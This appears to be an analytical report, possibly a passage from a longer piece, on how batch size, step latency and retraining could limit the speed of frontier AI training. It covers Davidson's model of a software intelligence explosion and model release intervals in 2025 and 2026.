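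They instead measured the critical batch size directly, by continuing to train partly trained versions of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on batches of different sizes. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. They then trained a new 1-billion-parameter model with small batches at first and larger ones later. It did slightly better than the original with 43% fewer steps.

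Larger batches sped up the training of BERT, an older language model, but only up to a point. *Power Lines* (2025) recounts how researchers cut its training time from three days to 76 minutes by raising the batch size from 65,000 tokens to 4 million. When they later doubled the batch size from about 8 million tokens to 17 million, training got no faster. *Power Lines* predicts a critical batch size of 12 million tokens for BERT, which is consistent with this result.

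The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. In earlier work cited by Merrill and colleagues, it grows with the square root of the amount of data. At that rate, a developer with 100 times as much data could use batches ten times as large, but would still need ten times as many training steps.

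### The latency limit

Each step also takes a minimum amount of time. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Engineers can divide the arithmetic within a layer among more chips, but the chips then have to combine their results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for starting a calculation on a chip and exchanging the results, and assume that each layer needs four such calculations per batch:

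shortest run = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × 4 × layers × 9 microseconds

The table applies their usual assumptions: 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens, and 20 training tokens for each parameter.

| Training compute | Steps | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (as much as Grok 4) | 10 million | 10 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 200 million | 8.5 days |
| 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 2 billion | 85 days |

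The last row is their latency limit for a three-month run. Beyond it, extra chips do not help at all.

Developers who pay for their chips would face a practical limit well before the latency limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that three-month training runs on H100s start to waste a lot of capacity above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. A developer with free chips could accept the waste and keep adding chips until it reached the latency limit.

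Real training runs take far longer than the ten hours in the table. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) simulated training a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s and found that each step took about 2.1 seconds. Using eight times as many chips cut this to about 0.56 seconds, and dividing the model further did not help. At that speed, 10 million steps would take 66 days, and the model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions imply for the first row is about 30 times as large as Min's. The 15 days of pretraining in the illustrative cycle are therefore possible in theory but would require much better engineering.

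In Min's main example, which is more extreme, developers run out of new text and train on the same text many times. Min found that smaller batches work better for this, probably because their noise keeps the model from memorising the text. Min extrapolated from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text would keep improving for about 214 passes. The run would need only 6,144 H100s but would take 22.6 years. Eight times as many chips would cut that to about six years. Min calls the numbers illustrative, and a developer would stop long before the last small improvements.

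Epoch AI estimates that latency limits training runs of up to nine months to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It assumes larger batches than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do, but also slower communication and many more layers, so the two estimates are close. The limit is at least 15 times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, so chips and power should limit training runs well before latency does.

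Better hardware would raise the latency limit somewhat. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could cut the delays about tenfold, which would allow runs up to 100 times as large. Larger batches or models with fewer layers could matter more. Their baseline has the critical batch size growing 3.2-fold when training compute grows 1,000-fold. The square-root rule gives 5.6-fold growth, and researchers at DeepSeek found nearly tenfold growth. If the DeepSeek finding holds for much larger models, the limit could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run that size would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

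With free chips, a single training run could grow to the latency limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, 40,000 times Grok 4's training compute. If ten times the training compute makes time horizons 2.8 times as long, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated from much smaller models, horizons would become about 120 times as long. That is seven doublings, or more than two years of progress at the recent pace. But the run would need more than 8 quadrillion tokens of data, near the top of Epoch AI's range for what might exist by 2030, and returns to compute may diminish at larger scales.

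A developer could take that step only once. Its next three-month run could not be larger unless the hardware or the training method improved, so further progress would depend on better algorithms and on how quickly the developer completed each cycle.

### How long training runs should last

Developers gain little from runs longer than about nine months, because a later start would give them better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* gives the formula behind this limit:

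longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of price-performance + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

The growth rates are logarithmic. If only hardware improved, at the rate Epoch AI assumed at the time, the answer would be about three and a half years. Epoch AI now puts the improvement in price-performance at 1.35-fold a year and in algorithms at threefold:

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

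The 90% interval for the result is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects training times to reach the limit in 2027, but this might not happen until September 2029.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the theory with past training runs. It finds that nearly all of the theory's upper limits hold, but that the data do not support its account of how researchers choose run lengths. The formula is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit on run length than as a prediction of it.

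If chips were free, a developer would have little reason to train for nine months. It could use more chips to do the same computation in less time, until serial steps limited the speed. Faster algorithmic progress also favours shorter runs. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the formula would give a run of about 44 days, even if hardware did not improve.

### Davidson's retraining model

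If AI took over AI research, better algorithms might arrive faster than developers could train models with them. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concluded that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. His two methods gave very different estimates of the delay.

The first method starts from his estimate that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If developers must also retrain the model in each cycle, they have to halve the training time as well to make the whole cycle twice as fast. This takes one more doubling of efficiency, which lets them train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The total rises from five doublings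 to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

The extra doubling required by retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. If one doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

Davidson's second method is a simple spreadsheet model. It starts just after a developer has used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI system that can do all AI research. At that point, algorithmic efficiency is doubling about every month, roughly ten times today's pace. The developer puts half of that compute into finding better algorithms and half into training the existing model further. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes into research, and every improvement takes effect immediately.

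The table shows how many months each version of the model takes to reach infinite capability. Real capability would reach some limit first, so these times are useful mainly for comparing the two versions.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With 100-day initial run | With 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
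| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the initial training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long, or 16 months instead of 5 in the middle case. If the initial run takes 30 days, retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long.

The two methods differ because the first, which suits gradual automation, assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up. Runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast as today. In the spreadsheet, which suits a sudden jump in automation, the initial run still takes 100 days at that point, so better algorithms take a long time to make much difference to a model that has already had so much training.

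Part of the delay in the spreadsheet comes from a shortage of compute rather than from serial time. Retraining takes half the compute away from research, which doubles the time needed for the first round of improvements. A developer with free compute could retrain and do research at full scale simultaneously, so its delay would be shorter.

However, both methods assume that developers can keep shortening their runs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicts that training time will eventually reach a minimum. Suppose the first generation takes 100 days and each later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 200 days. If no generation can take less than 10 days, only 21 fit into the first year. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it could never become infinite.

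Making better training data could add to the delay. In a later analysis, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson argues that developers now get much of their best data from human experts and from software that people wrote. AI systems that surpassed those experts would have to create better data themselves, for example by thinking about each problem for longer. He suggests that every step might take 50% longer but that progress would still accelerate, because the slowdown would be about the same each time. If everything in the spreadsheet took 50% longer, 16 months would become 24.

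### Ways to avoid long retraining

Developers can use efficiency gains to train models faster, as the first method assumes. An algorithm that halves the number of training steps also halves the minimum length of the run. An algorithm that halves the arithmetic in each step but needs just as many steps saves time only until latency limits the speed of each step. The second kind of algorithm would be less useful to a developer with free chips, because the developer could already do all the arithmetic it needed.

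Developers can also improve a model without pretraining a new one, by giving it better tools and instructions, making it run faster, or training it further with reinforcement learning. The column without retraining shows the delay if all progress came from such improvements. If only some of it does, the delay should fall between that column and the others. Davidson thinks these improvements could allow a very fast explosion even if pretraining stayed slow.

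Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he describes this later training as messy work in which developers train and sometimes merge many versions of a model to add abilities one at a time. He thinks developers will learn to train models continuously while customers use them, but points out that this would leave no time for the usual safety training. A reader replied that AI systems better than the best human researchers would also be better at the messy work, and much faster. Such systems could reduce the time people spend choosing data and judging results, but the training itself would still take time.

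### Release intervals in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers now release models more often than they could if each one needed its own full cycle. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, with five other Opus models in between. The average interval was 2.3 months, shorter than the roughly three months Davidson gives for a typical training run.

Anthropic must therefore have overlapped its development cycles, reused pretrained models, or both. Developers rarely disclose which releases share a pretrained model, and version numbers are partly a marketing choice. Some steps between versions were also small, such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

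The intervals fit the claim that developers can make progress without pretraining a new model each time. They do not show that such progress could continue for years, because developers also trained new models during the period and could build on them.

Major new versions came less often. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. A major version does not always involve a larger training run, and GPT-5 did not. If pretraining took three of the 13 months before GPT-6 Astra, doing it instantly would have cut the interval to ten months, making the pace only 1.3 times as fast. However, release dates are an imperfect measure of development time because developers have held back some models for safety reasons.

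There is less evidence that developers use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Meta took 72 days to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and OpenAI probably took longer to train GPT-4.5. Developers have so far used better algorithms to make models more capable, which made sense while chips were scarce and waiting another month did them little harm. If AI research became fully automated within a year or two, the first run would probably last at least as long as the 100 days in Davidson's spreadsheet. The longer delays in his table would then be the better guide, except where developers could improve the model without pretraining it again.
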